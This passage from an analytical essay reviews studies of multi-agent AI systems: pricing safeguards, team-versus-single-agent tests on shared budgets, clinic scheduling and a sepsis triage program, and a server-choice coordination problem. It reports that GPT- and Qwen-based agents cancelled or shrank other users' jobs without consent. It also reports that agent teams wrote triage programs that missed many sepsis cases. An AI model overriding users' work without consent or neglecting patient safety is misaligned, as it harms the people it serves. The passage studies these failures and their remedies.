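2. **Ring-fence the losses.** Harm that spreads beyond the system should stay below the level at which it becomes contagious, whether that means a run of trades, a traffic jam or harmful posts on social media.
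3. **Specify the simulations.** Designers should state how many simulated environments they used, of what types and over what range of situations, so that regulators can check the learned behaviour.

All three would be useful for pricing agents. A comparison with ordinary pricing would reveal the overcharging if it measured what buyers pay, and a price cap would limit it. The simulations should include other companies' agents, because a model's behaviour among copies of itself did not predict what happened in Lee's mixed markets.

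These safeguards require designers to document in advance how each agent might respond to the others' policies. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the theory of multi-agent learning could not yet support this. The convergence proofs described earlier still cover only narrow cases, so I expect ring-fencing to be the most practical of the three safeguards because it needs the least prediction.

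### One agent each, or one for everybody

The most detailed recent tests of groups of agents use language models whose developers had not trained them together on a cooperative objective. The tests therefore show problems that such objectives would have to solve, but they are not evidence that the objectives fail.

Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one agent per user, and two of their settings show these problems in detail. In the budget setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared allowance permitted. They didn't rank their jobs but mentioned deadlines and what would happen if they missed them. In the clinic setting, urgent patients called a clinic with a full calendar. An agent succeeded only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient they displaced got a new one.

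| Setting and model | One agent for all | Team that can message | Same team, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | – |
| Budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | – |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

The budget scores are percentages of the best attainable value, and the clinic scores are success rates.

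In the budget setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent.

A higher total value was not always good for each user. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so training agents on total value alone could have rewarded them for cancelling other people's work. To discourage this, the objective would need to include each user's consent or how evenly the benefits are shared.

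In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had the information they needed but failed to act on it. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run. Opus 5 agents tended to offer a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to suggest a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Messaging didn't necessarily help. In the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messaging and 69.5% with it, perhaps because both kinds of team could read shared notes about the patients.

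Three instructions let the teams overtake the single agent:

- Do not send an urgent patient to any alternative to a same-day visit.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, such as a relative, and look up the patient's record under the caller's family name.
- Book the appointment before ending the call.

The single agent's scores come from the original instructions, and it might have improved with the new ones too. Still, the gains suggest that much of the team's problem was the lack of a clear common priority rather than a conflict between users. A common reward could also provide that priority.

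In a third setting, agents failed in a way that neither rewards nor instructions would easily fix. Groups of users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. The researchers reran failed Claude runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the check and 45.5% of reruns without it.

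### Teams with the same goal

Agents that all work for the same employer may still neglect other people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They gave one version of the task to a single agent and the other to a project manager with eight programmers. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

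The agents had to choose between saving money and saving patients. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 across all 100 patients even if the program never treated anyone by mistake.

Teams chose to save more money than single agents did, and their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour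 on its own, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team was assigned one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker on the news task.

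Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and nearly to that level on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

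The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is a judgement about how to weigh money against lives that most people would probably share here. A hospital could give every programmer a reason to care about the patients by rewarding the whole team for the finished program's results, but only if the reward put enough weight on missed cases. Sharing one score among nine agents would also bring back the problem of credit assignment.

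### Agents that all make the same good choice

Agents can also waste resources when each acts sensibly on accurate information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests 16 language-model agents, each with one job to run on either of two servers. Server A breaks down and then recovers, but the outdated official status report still lists it as unavailable. The agents then see a record of a job that has just succeeded on A.

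At the last decision, nine jobs remain. A can handle six and B can handle two, so the number completed is

*min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)*

Sending seven requests to server A and two to server B would complete eight jobs. If all nine go to A, only six succeed. With four of the five models tested, all nine went to A nearly every time. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

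This result arose because all nine agents received identical information and responded in the same way, not because they were selfish. Each agent had instructions to complete only its own job, but if the other eight choose A, an agent has a two-in-three chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B, so choosing B would have served it better. The best that identical agents can do is to choose A at random about 74% of the time, which completes 7.4 jobs on average. Telling two of the models how many jobs were left did not solve the problem.

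Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation of what it was for, did help two of the four models in a further test:

| Average jobs completed | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same number for everyone | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Each server received almost the same total number of requests whether the numbers were shared or different. The improvement came from how the choices were spread within each group. The other two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, kept choosing A almost every time.

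A common reward would not fix this by itself. An idle server would lower every agent's reward, but agents with the same policy and the same information would still have no way to decide which of them should use B. Training a separate policy for each agent could lead them to choose different servers. Individual preferences could do the same if they differ, but nine agents whose users all prefer server A would still crowd it.
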